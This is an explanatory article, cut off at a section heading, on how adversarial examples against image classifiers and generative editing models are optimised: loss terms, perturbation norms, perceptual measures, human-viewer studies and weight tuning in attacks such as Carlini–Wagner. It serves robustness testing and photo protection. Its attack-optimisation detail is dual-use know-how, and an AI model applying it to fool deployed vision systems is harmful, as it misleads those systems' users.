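# Trade-offs between goals in adversarial example generation with weighted loss terms

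## What an adversarial example must achieve, and how its goals compete

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unintended output. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a typical case. VGG-19, an image classifier, recognises a photo of a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel value by at most 4, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, makes it pick a wrong category, though people can't see the change.

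An adversarial example is meant to make a model err without people noticing anything. If the model generates images or sound, the example's maker usually also cares about the quality of the output. These goals compete, so the maker usually combines them in one formula, as a weighted sum. The choice of formula matters both to people who test their own models and to readers of papers that claim a better trade-off.

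### From a gradient to an altered image

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes, robin, wren and thrush, and gives a photo the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

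A loss is a single number that measures how far an output is from the desired one. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the robin above, it is 0.07; if the probability of "robin" fell to 10%, it would be 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each variable increases. In training, engineers take the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjust those. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the pixels.

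The fast gradient sign method, which produced the robin example, does this in one step. With *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label and ℓ for the loss, it adds

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y)\big)$$

so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The change is tiny per pixel, but there are many pixels. To a first approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 4 an average slope of just 0.00001 per level would raise the loss by about 6, enough to push a confident "robin" below 1%. Real slopes change along the way, which is why stronger attacks go in smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the slopes after each step and pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the limit.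 Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, for instance, take ten steps of 1.6 levels inside a limit of 16.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, so its natural aim is to raise the loss on the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, so it lowers the loss on that answer instead. Here, "attack loss" means a term that falls in both cases as the model moves towards the intended error. It is minus the cross-entropy of the correct class in an untargeted attack and the cross-entropy of the target class in a targeted one.

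### Size, success, and whose model

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original. Researchers measure its size with norms. The L0 norm counts the changed values (strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but everyone calls it one). The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. On an image of three grey pixels they already disagree:

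| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |

The second perturbation is the smallest by L0 and the largest by L∞, while the third is the largest by L0 and the smallest by L∞. The first two are the same size by L2. A claim to have found "the smallest perturbation" is therefore unclear unless it names the norm. Many attacks set a budget ε, which is a fixed upper limit on one of these norms, most often L∞. None of the three norms measures what a person sees, so papers often add perceptual measures.

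The success rate is the share of altered inputs that cause the intended error. If a model gives 870 of 1,000 altered photos a wrong label, the untargeted rate is 87%. The targeted rate on the same photos can't be higher, because every photo given the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success.

An attack's success rate also depends on the model it is measured on. People who test their own classifier can compute gradients on it directly. Someone without access to the target model has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hope that it transfers. Dai and colleagues craft their examples on the classifier ResNet-50 and test them on seven others, but their headline success rate averages over all eight models, including the surrogate, as they disclose. Because an attack usually does best on the model it was computed on, this average probably overstates how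 well the examples transfer to other models.

### Two makers and three goals

A tester who wants to know whether an image classifier withstands small changes needs attack strength, because a weak attack would make a fragile model look robust. The tester also needs imperceptibility, because if the alteration makes a robin look like a wren to everybody, then "wren" is the right answer and the test has not exposed an error. Output quality hardly matters here, since the classifier outputs only a label, which has no quality to assess.

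A woman about to post a portrait may want face-editing software to fail on it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, formulates this problem as two conditions. The altered photo must stay within a small distance of the original, so that it keeps its value to human viewers. The software must also fail to produce its intended output, even if somebody re-encodes or cleans the photo first. She can alter the photo only before release, and she seldom knows which software will process it, so she too depends on surrogates.

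The portrait example illustrates competing goals well, but it is doubtful how well the protection works in practice. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence from sustained use for any safeguard against generative editing. The tests in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) indicate that pixel-level protections do not reliably survive sequences of common image transformations.

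Her case brings in the third goal, which concerns the quality of the images that editing software produces. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks meant to make those images worse. One attack perturbs a photo so that the editing model's encoder, which compresses the photo into an internal representation, maps it close to the representation of a plain grey image. Edits of the protected photo then come out unrealistic or unrelated to it.

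Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, point out that a successful edit must follow the instruction and leave everything else intact, including the face. Their method, FaceLock, has the narrower goal of ruining the face while letting the edit go ahead. In their example, the software puts the person in a police uniform. A face-recognition model scores the edited face's similarity to the original at 0.972 without protection and 0.093 with FaceLock.

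Other makers want the model's wrong output to look plausible. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, attack models that generate driving videos from maps and from boxes marking the positions of objects. They perturb those inputs so that the video looks realistic but shows the wrong things, such as a red light where there was a green one. Success is harder to define for these videos than for labels. On one of the two models, human raters counted 55% of the targeted attacks as successes and GPT-5 counted 30%. An attacker may have the same aim with classifiers that label every pixel of a street scene. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, list "output imperceptibility" among an attacker's possible aims, meaning that the false labelling should still look like plausible traffic.

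Some tasks require preserving the quality of the model's output, others require degrading it, and sometimes one task requires both. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect a photo so that malicious edits are blocked and ordinary edits are unchanged. "Preserves quality" in an abstract can refer to the altered input, the model's output, or only some of its outputs, and readers need to know which before comparing numbers.

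### When one attack beats another

With several goals, "better" needs a definition. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no achievable outcome dominates. Here are five invented attacks, with visibility measured as the share of viewers who notice the change:

| Attack | Success rate (higher is better) | Visibility (lower is better) | Dominated by |
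|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | none |
| B | 80% | 20% | none |
| C | 75% | 30% | B |
| D | 50% | 8% | none |
| E | 50% | 12% | D |

If these five attacks were the only ones possible, A, B and D would form the Pareto front. There is no reason to use C, since B succeeds more often and fewer people notice it. E is weakly Pareto-optimal because no attack is better in both respects, but D has the same success rate and is less visible. Choosing among A, B and D requires a judgement about how much visibility an extra success is worth, which can't be determined from the table.

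Salman and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise of the same intensity, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are. The FID between edits of protected and unprotected photos was 83 for the noise, 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for a more computationally demanding attack on the whole editing process. The aim was to make the edits differ, so both attacks beat the noise. These scores don't show whether the attacks are also less visible than the noise, because patterns of equal intensity can differ in how easily people see them.

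The survey by Guo and colleagues describes success and imperceptibility as goals that often conflict, since stronger perturbations succeed more often and are easier to see. This is true when strengthening a single attack, but the stronger of two attacks is not necessarily more visible when both are tuned to succeed equally often. Dai and colleagues varied each attack's budget and found that, at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all their measures of imperceptibility, although the same attacks had scored worse at a fixed budget. Moving along a Pareto front improves one goal but worsens another. A "better trade-off" should mean replacing a dominated attack with one that improves at least one of the goals being compared and worsens none.

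### Adding the goals into one loss

It is possible to keep the goals apart during the search. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) includes a formulation with attack intensity and visibility as two separate objectives, which an evolutionary algorithm balances by working on a whole population of candidates. Gradient methods need one number to descend, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

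$$L(\delta) = w_a\,A(x+\delta) \;+\; w_p\,P(\delta) \;+\; s\,w_q\,Q(x+\delta)$$

Here *A* is the attack loss, and *P* measures how large or how visible the perturbation is. *Q* measures the damage to the quality of the model's output, and the sign *s* is +1 if the maker wants to preserve that quality and −1 if the maker wants to ruin it. When ruining the output is the only aim, as with the portrait, the last term is the attack loss and *A* drops out. The weights *w* are positive numbers, and raising one makes the minimisation favour that goal more over the others. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all three by the same positive factor doesn't move the minimum.

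The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so if the attack term pushes a pixel up by 3 and the visibility term pulls it down by 2, the pixel moves up by 1. A formula of this kind sometimes describes the goals of an attack more than the code. Guo and colleagues write their driving-video attack as a weighted sum, with one term for the size of the perturbation, one for the fidelity of the video and one for similarity to the target, but their algorithm runs in two stages, the first of which ends when the fidelity loss falls below a threshold.

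The five invented attacks show how the weight *w* affects which attack is chosen. Each attack's score is *w* times its failure rate plus its visibility, and the lowest score wins. With *w* = 1, B wins with a score of 20 + 20 = 40. A wins with *w* = 2, and D wins with *w* = 0.25. C and E don't win at any positive weight. Because B wins for every *w* from 0.4 to about 1.3, adjusting the weight within that range has no effect, but moving it past either end abruptly switches the choice to another attack.

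Anyone who builds or judges such a loss therefore has to ask how its weights were chosen. *UniAda* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, notes that equal weights may misstate the importance of each goal, and that grid search takes considerable computation because it tries many combinations. The printed weights can also mislead. Shen and colleagues give their blocking term a weight of 1 and their preserving term 0.1, a ratio of ten to one. But the blocking term sums over 30 prompts and the preserving term over 10, so if every prompt contributed equally before weighting, the effective ratio would be thirty to one.

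Two more problems remain even when the weights are sensible. First, some outcomes on a Pareto front may not minimise any weighted sum, so tuning the weights will never find them. Second, leaving a term out of the loss is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. If the loss contains only *P*, the best "attack" is the unaltered photo. The result can be an image of pure noise if the loss contains only *A* and there is no budget.

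## Choosing a measure for each goal

The weighted sum doesn't specify how to measure *A*, *P* and *Q*, so each needs a formula. A formula that works well in the loss is often a poor one to report, and vice versa. For instance, testers want to know the success rate, but a single photo either fools the model or doesn't, and a tiny change to its pixels almost never alters that. The gradient of success is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the optimisation needs a smoother substitute.

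### Attack strength

Write *z* for the logits, *y* for the correct class and *p* for the probability the model assigns to it. The usual attack losses for an untargeted attack are

$$A_{\text{CE}} = \ln p, \qquad A_{\text{prob}} = p, \qquad A_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The first is minus the cross-entropy. The margin, which the Carlini–Wagner attack made popular, is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The attacker picks a number κ ≥ 0, and the loss stops falling once a wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0 it reaches zero as soon as a rival draws level and stays there. The toy classifier with the robin, wren and thrush shows the difference:

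| State of the photo | Logits (robin, wren, thrush) | ln *p* | *p* | Clipped margin, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4, 1, 0 | −0.07 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Just misclassified | 2, 2.5, 0 | −1.02 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Far past the error | −2, 7, 0 | −9.00 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Between the last two rows the label stays "wren", yet ln *p* falls by another 8, and it has no lower bound. In a weighted sum, a fall that large can outweigh the penalty for a lot of visible noise. The probability itself can fall by at most another 0.36. The clipped margin stops falling once the attack succeeds, so from then on only the visibility term drives the optimisation, shrinking the perturbation until the photo sits right at the boundary. This reduces the noise but leaves a fragile example, since a slight re-encoding may bring "robin" back. A positive κ makes the example somewhat less fragile.

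The losses also differ in the size of their gradients. With respect to the robin's logit, ln *p* has a slope of 1 − *p*, the probability has a slope of *p*(1 − *p*), and the margin has a slope of 1 until the clipping starts. If the model gives the robin a probability of 99.99%, both probability-based losses start with a slope of about 0.0001. Such a small slope has little effect on an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but it matters a great deal in a sum, where the attack term has to outweigh a visibility term. This is one reason the choice of attack loss changes the results.

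For a targeted attack with target class *t*, the corresponding measures are −ln *p*ₜ, which approaches zero but never reaches it; 1 − *p*ₜ; and the largest other logit minus the target logit, again clipped at −κ. Reported margins are hard to compare across models because logits have no common scale. Doubling all of a model's logits doubles every margin without changing any label. The success rate is comparable across models, and the probability of the wrong class can be reported with it when the size of the change in output matters.

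### Visibility measured against the original

The norms from the previous section reappear in many papers as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With MSE for the mean squared change per pixel value,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and higher means closer to the original. If every value moves by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, measured 30.4 for the fast gradient sign method at that budget. PSNR is just the L2 norm on another scale, so it ignores where in the picture the change sits.

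The structural similarity index (SSIM) does take the surroundings into account. It compares the images window by window, using the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σₓₓ′ of the two versions:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values up to 255, prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Random noise of ±4 levels has a variance of 16. Adding it to blank sky, where the original variance and the covariance are zero, gives a window score of about 58.5/74.5 = 0.79. On foliage with a variance of 1,000, the same noise gives a score of 0.99. People also seem to notice noise less in detailed images. Liu and colleagues' participants had more trouble spotting it in detailed photos than in synthetic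 digits on clean backgrounds.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a neural network trained on image recognition and compares the activations inside it:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(f^l_{hw}(x) - f^l_{hw}(x')\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here *f* is the vector of activations in layer *l* at position (*h*, *w*), scaled to length 1, and *H* and *W* are the layer's height and width. The LPIPS weights *w* were fitted to people's choices of which of two distorted patches looked more like a reference. Identical images have distance 0.

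An LPIPS value is hard to interpret without reference points. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations with a budget of 8 levels had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Some of the perturbations were perceptible on close inspection. With the same budget, the fast gradient sign examples of Liu and colleagues averaged 0.011, about a sixth as much. The two studies used different images and attacks, and possibly different versions of LPIPS, so LPIPS values from separate papers shouldn't be compared directly.

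Colour causes a further problem. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) adds CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula based on the Lab colour space, which is meant to make equal distances look equally different. *Anti-I2V* (2026), a protection against software that animates photos, perturbs images in Lab space. Its SSIM of 0.80 was the lowest of the six methods compared and its PSNR the second lowest, but its LPIPS was the third best. *Anti-I2V* argues that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour changes that people hardly notice. That is plausible, but the argument also favours the paper's own method, and only a test with human viewers could settle it.

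All these measures need the original. The natural image quality evaluator (NIQE) doesn't. It summarises local brightness patterns in many undistorted photos by a mean vector ν and a covariance matrix Σ, does the same for patches of the image under test, and computes

$$D = \sqrt{(\nu - \nu')^{\top} \left(\frac{\Sigma + \Sigma'}{2}\right)^{-1} (\nu - \nu')}$$

A low NIQE value means that the image has the statistics of a natural photo. NIQE suits attacks that recolour or redraw a picture whose original the viewer will never see. It doesn't measure whether the picture still shows the same thing, so a crisp photo of a wren would score well as an altered version of a robin photo. A grainy original scores badly even when unaltered, so the change in NIQE is more informative than its value.

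### What viewers notice

Liu and colleagues tested 24 such measures against people. They implemented 20 attacks. Half of them alter inputs to a finished model, and the other half are backdoor attacks, which make a model respond to a hidden trigger, for instance by tampering with its training data or adding a small component to the network. Computer science students returned 1,526 questionnaires with about 30,000 judgements, under three conditions:

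| Participants saw | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Rank correlation of flagging with LPIPS | with PSNR | with L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beside altered image | 75.9% | 5.2% | 0.78 | −0.82 | 0.68 |
| Three other images from the dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 0.64 | −0.59 | 0.54 |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 0.59 | −0.48 | 0.38 |

Viewers without references seem easier to fool once false alarms are taken into account, although Liu and colleagues take the rise in detection from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against this. Subtracting the false-alarm rates from the detection rates leaves 71, 50 and 44 percentage points, so participants without references had become more suspicious but no better at telling the images apart. Detection rates are therefore very hard to interpret without false-alarm rates.

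A test of whether people notice an attack's changes should show them the original image only if they would have it in actual use. When an attack applied an Instagram filter, 98.6% of viewers who had the original beside the altered image flagged it, compared with 33% to 39% of those who didn't. Strangers who see a protected portrait online don't have the original, but the person who posts it can compare it with their own copy and may dislike the changes.

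Among the noise-based attacks, LPIPS correlated with flagging at 0.81 in the middle condition and the L∞ norm at only 0.05. Most of these attacks had the same budget of 8 levels and used it fully, so L∞ could hardly separate them. Other studies confirm that equal budgets don't give equal visibility. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, surveyed 127 people about images with an L∞ limit of 0.05, roughly 13 levels, and more than half called the results of two of the attacks "very much visible". In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants picked out 84% of one attack's images and about 30% of another's, both with a budget of 16. These percentages only show how visible the attacks were relative to each other. All 40 images were perturbed, but the participants believed that half were and had to pick 20, so the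 average had to be near 50% however visible the noise was.

The most careful recent study, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), reports much worse results for the measures. *SCOOTER* tested six attacks that have no norm limit. Three recolour photos, and three redraw them with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The 346 participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered photos from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks mixed in. These checks are needed because crowdworkers' answers can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tried the crowdworking platform Mechanical Turk, workers flagged about half of the identical pairs and about half of the totally different ones.

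Across Fazlija and colleagues' experiments, including a follow-up with a seventh attack, real photos received average ratings between 0.49 and 1.03. Altered photos averaged between −1.69 and −0.52 in the main study. AdvPP had the best rating of the attacks but fooled the classifier on only 8% of photos, while Natural Color Fool had the worst and fooled it on 92%. The classifier had been hardened against small perturbations, which probably forced the attacks to make bigger changes than their inventors had shown.

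Fazlija and colleagues also compared ratings of individual images with 15 measures that compare each image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The best measure for each attack had a rank correlation with the ratings of only 0.10 to 0.46, depending on the attack. TOPIQ, a newer learned measure, was best for four of the six attacks. Scores that compare whole sets of images did no better, and one ranked Natural Color Fool first.

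LPIPS reaches 0.78 in Liu and colleagues' study, while nothing exceeds 0.46 in Fazlija and colleagues' study, partly because the two made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared average detection rates across attacks that ranged from faint noise to a cartoon cat blended over the whole picture, and such different attacks are easy to rank. Fazlija and colleagues compared images within one attack and deliberately never showed raters the matching original. Noise in their ratings must also play a part, since by their counts a Natural Color Fool image got fewer than two ratings on average. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because an AdvPP image got about ten, and the best correlation for AdvPP was the lowest of any attack. The measures look usable for spotting large differences between noise-like perturbations and close to useless for deciding which of two recoloured photos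 looks more natural. They may fail more widely near the threshold of visibility. A behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) suggested that neither pixel norms nor SSIM match the differences people can just notice.

If viewers in a human trial rate altered and real images about equally, there may be no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore set a tolerance of 0.2 rating points and run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that real photos score more than 0.2 points higher than altered ones and one against the reverse. They count an attack as imperceptible only if the data rule out both possibilities, and none of the attacks in their study met that standard.

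Few papers test their images on human viewers. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that 26 volunteers, comparing protected and original faces side by side, performed at chance with a perturbation budget of 4. The 780 judgements are decent evidence that viewers can't tell the two apart, though chance performance is not an equivalence test. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants judged 91.5% of the clean images to be originals, compared with 57% of the images from a diffusion-based attack and 11.5% to 19.2% of those from the other attacks. The paper calls this result a directional signal, which seems right.

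Under Fazlija and colleagues' plan, a full study of one attack costs about £215. They also had GPT-4o rate the images, for at most about $5 per attack. It flagged 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks but only 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found hardest to detect.

### Output quality

When the attacked model is generative, *Q* depends on whether the maker of the adversarial example wants to ruin the output, steer it, or change one part of it.

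To ruin an output, the obvious loss is minus its distance from the normal output. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *PhaseBreak*, work on features inside the model instead. They protect photos against image-to-video models, which animate a still picture. Their method records the features that the unaltered photo produces over time, swaps neighbouring moments, and optimises the perturbation so that the protected photo produces the shuffled sequence. Four further terms reward abrupt change. The finished video is then measured by optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames:

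| | Stable Video Diffusion | DynamiCrafter |
|---|---|---|
| *Protected photo against the original* | | |
| PSNR | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| SSIM | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| LPIPS | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| *Video, change from unprotected* | | |
| Acceleration of motion | +59% | +635% |
| Inconsistency of direction | +461% | +48% |
| Frame-to-frame alignment error | +32% | +146% |
| Smoothness of motion | −0.6% | −3.8% |

A PSNR of 37.5 dB is surprisingly high for a budget of 16 levels, since changing every value by the full 16 would give only 24 dB. It corresponds to a typical change of about 3.4 levels. This must be partly because a mask restricts the perturbation to the person in the photo, so the untouched background lowers the average error. If the person filled a quarter of the frame, the typical change on the person would be about 6.8 levels. Fidelity figures for masked and unmasked perturbations are therefore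 not directly comparable.

The video measures also depend on what counts as a "ruined" video. MEDUSA, a rival method designed to suppress motion, cut acceleration by 83% on Stable Video Diffusion and made the motion smoother, so it fails by three of the four video measures in the table. Only the inconsistency of direction rose, by 537%, which is more than PhaseBreak achieved. Yet a nearly still image is unlikely to satisfy someone who wanted to make a stranger's portrait dance. Zhang and colleagues report no viewers' ratings of the photos or the videos, so it is unclear how bad a video with 59% more acceleration looks.

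Steering needs a destination. Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021), in *TAFIM*, make face-editing models return a plain coloured image, with a different colour for each model so that people can see which one was used. Leaving out a second pair of terms for a perturbation shared by all photos, their loss is

$$L = \|G(x+\delta) - Y\|_2 + \lambda \|\delta\|_2$$

where *G* is the editing model, *Y* the chosen output and λ the weight on the size of the perturbation. The distance to *Y* measures success completely here, because nobody needs a blue rectangle to look plausible.

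In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked models that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it from the code, and they wanted the results to look plausible. In their scenario, a sender compresses what looks like a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's copy of the model turns the code into a picture the attacker chose. One of their losses is the distance between the output and the model's own reconstruction of a real target image. A small distance implies that the output has changed as intended and looks about as good as the model's usual reconstructions.

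If any convincing picture of the target class is acceptable, there is no single *Y*, and content and plausibility need separate measures. A classifier or human raters can check what the output shows. Realism ratings or the Fréchet Inception Distance between steered and ordinary outputs can measure plausibility. Kos and colleagues also tried using a classifier alone as the loss. The classifier sometimes gave wrong labels with high confidence to codes far from its training data, and the generative model could not turn those codes into plausible pictures.

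An attack meant to harm one output and spare the rest also needs two figures. Assion and colleagues describe attacks on street-scene labelling that remove the pedestrians, or shrink them so that they seem further away, and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose an attacker wants to remove pedestrians that cover 2,000 of 100,000 pixels. A perturbation that changes no labels still matches the attacker's desired labelling on 98% of the pixels. An overall agreement score would make this failed attack look successful, so the share of pedestrian pixels relabelled and the share of other pixels preserved must be reported separately. Protections meant to block malicious edits but permit ordinary ones also need a separate figure for each goal.

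### Why the reported measure should differ from the optimised one

Every measure is sometimes inaccurate about the property it stands for. These errors may not matter much on a handful of ordinary images, but an optimiser searches an enormous number of possible perturbations for those with good scores, whether or not the scores are accurate. It therefore tends to find perturbations that score better than they should.

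Many programs compute SSIM on a grey version of the image. The usual conversion weights green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114, so raising every blue value by 50 levels and lowering every green value by about 10 leaves the grey image almost unchanged. The SSIM stays close to 1 while the photo takes on an obvious tint. An attack that minimises 1 − SSIM can add such a tint with almost no penalty, and reporting SSIM as evidence of invisibility will not reveal it. *DASH* (2025) is one attack that uses SSIM as its main imperceptibility measure during optimisation. High SSIM values for such an attack show that the optimisation worked, but showing that people can't see the change requires other evidence.

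Learned measures have the same problem, since they are neural networks and have adversarial examples of their own. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal (2023) took a reference image and two distorted versions, then perturbed the version closer to the reference until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. Changes meant to be imperceptible could flip the ranking for every measure tested. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) also fooled measures that need no original, and confirmed in an experiment with viewers that the perturbations were invisible. An attack on images exploits the same mismatch between the score and human perception in the opposite direction, by keeping the score good while the change becomes visible.

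Optimising LPIPS and then reporting a closely related measure is a weak safeguard, because Ghildyal's examples against LPIPS also transferred to other measures. Robust versions, such as those in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), should be harder to exploit. A sounder plan is to optimise whichever measure gives useful gradients, report at least one built on a different principle, and have people judge a random sample of the final images. Attack strength can be handled the same way, by optimising a margin or cross-entropy loss on the surrogate and reporting the success rate on models not used in the search.

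## Setting the weights in a summed loss

Once each goal has a formula, the attacker has to decide how much weight to give each one. The terms are rarely in the same units. A perturbation might have an L2 norm of 2 while the attack loss falls from 50 to 0.01 during the search, so giving both terms a weight of 1 doesn't make them equally important.

### One constant and a search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen label *t*. They couldn't solve that problem directly, so they minimised

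$$c\,\|\delta\| + \ell(x+\delta,\, t)$$

while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. For convex losses this would give the exact answer, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. They ran the minimisation with L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature, and did a line search over *c*, which means trying one value, checking the label and trying another. They found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255.

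Here *c* multiplies the distance, so raising *c* shrinks the perturbation but makes the attack more likely to fail. The best value is the largest *c* at which the attack still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues say they look for the minimum *c*, which seems to be a mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, uses the same formula and describes raising *c* until an adversarial example appears, which would be the wrong direction. Anyone reimplementing an attack should check which term the constant multiplies.

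Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant on the other term:

$$D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

*D* is a distance, and *f* is an attack loss that is zero or less exactly when the model outputs the target label. The clipped logit margin from the previous section, with κ = 0, worked best as *f*. Tests of this *f* on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, used values of *c* spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when *c* was below 0.1. It always succeeded when *c* was above 1, but the perturbations got larger.

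They use the smallest *c* for which the attack succeeds, and find it by binary search, lowering *c* after a success and raising it after a failure. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the one from the best *c* in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. In their comparison of attack losses, they used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

This search budget is generous. In the paper's own tests, 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the result from 10,000. The range of weights from 0.01 to 100 spans a factor of 10,000, and five halvings on a logarithmic scale narrow it to a factor of 1.33. A tester with many images could run five rounds of 1,000 steps, which is a fortieth of the computation, and would probably get slightly larger perturbations.

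### Why a large constant does harm

It isn't obvious why the perturbation should grow with *c* once the attack succeeds. Suppose the target class trails by 3 logits, and each unit of perturbation in the best direction closes the gap by 1. With squared distance, the loss for a perturbation of size *d* is

$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(3 - d,\, 0)$$

If *c* is below 6, the minimum is at *d* = *c*/2, which is too small to change the label. For every *c* from 6 upwards, the minimum is at *d* = 3, so in theory raising *c* further doesn't change the perturbation. The extra distortion that Carlini and Wagner measured above *c* = 1 must occur because the search doesn't reach the minimum.

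Their explanation is that a large *c* makes the first steps greedy. The attack loss then dominates the gradient of the sum, so the search moves in whichever direction lowers that loss fastest. Once it crosses into the target class, the distance term pulls it back towards the original, but only to a nearby point on the boundary. The search will miss any closer point on another part of the boundary.

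A fixed *c* does even worse when the relative size of the two terms changes during the search. An attack loss such as max(0.5 − *p*ₜ, 0) falls linearly as the target's probability *p*ₜ rises. At the original image, the model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, and small changes to the pixels barely affect *p*ₜ. Carlini and Wagner report an average slope of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For the search to move at all, *c* has to exceed one divided by the slope, which is about a million at the original and 2 at the adversarial example, so no single value suits both. Their search found an average constant of 10⁶ for this loss, which was far too large by the time the image neared the boundary.

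They compared seven attack losses and found a roughly threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Four of the seven, on 1,000 MNIST cases, show the pattern:

| Attack loss | Random target: success | Random target: mean L2 | Hardest target: success | Hardest target: mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped logit margin | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Cross-entropy of the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
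| Clipped gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| max(0.5 − *p*ₜ, 0) | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |

The attack that failed most often has the smallest mean perturbation in the last column. The means include only successful attempts, and the 18% that succeeded were presumably the easy cases, so a mean perturbation size is misleading without the success rate.

Cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations 25% to 29% larger than the margin loss's, while the probability-based losses failed on about half of the random targets. These results don't match Carlini and Wagner's description of cross-entropy as the worst of the seven losses. Their diagnosis is convincing for the losses that follow the probability itself, but it doesn't fit cross-entropy well. The cross-entropy −ln *p*ₜ has a slope of magnitude 1 − *p*ₜ with respect to the target's logit, which is close to 1 at the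 original image, so the search has no trouble starting.

### Balancing three or more terms

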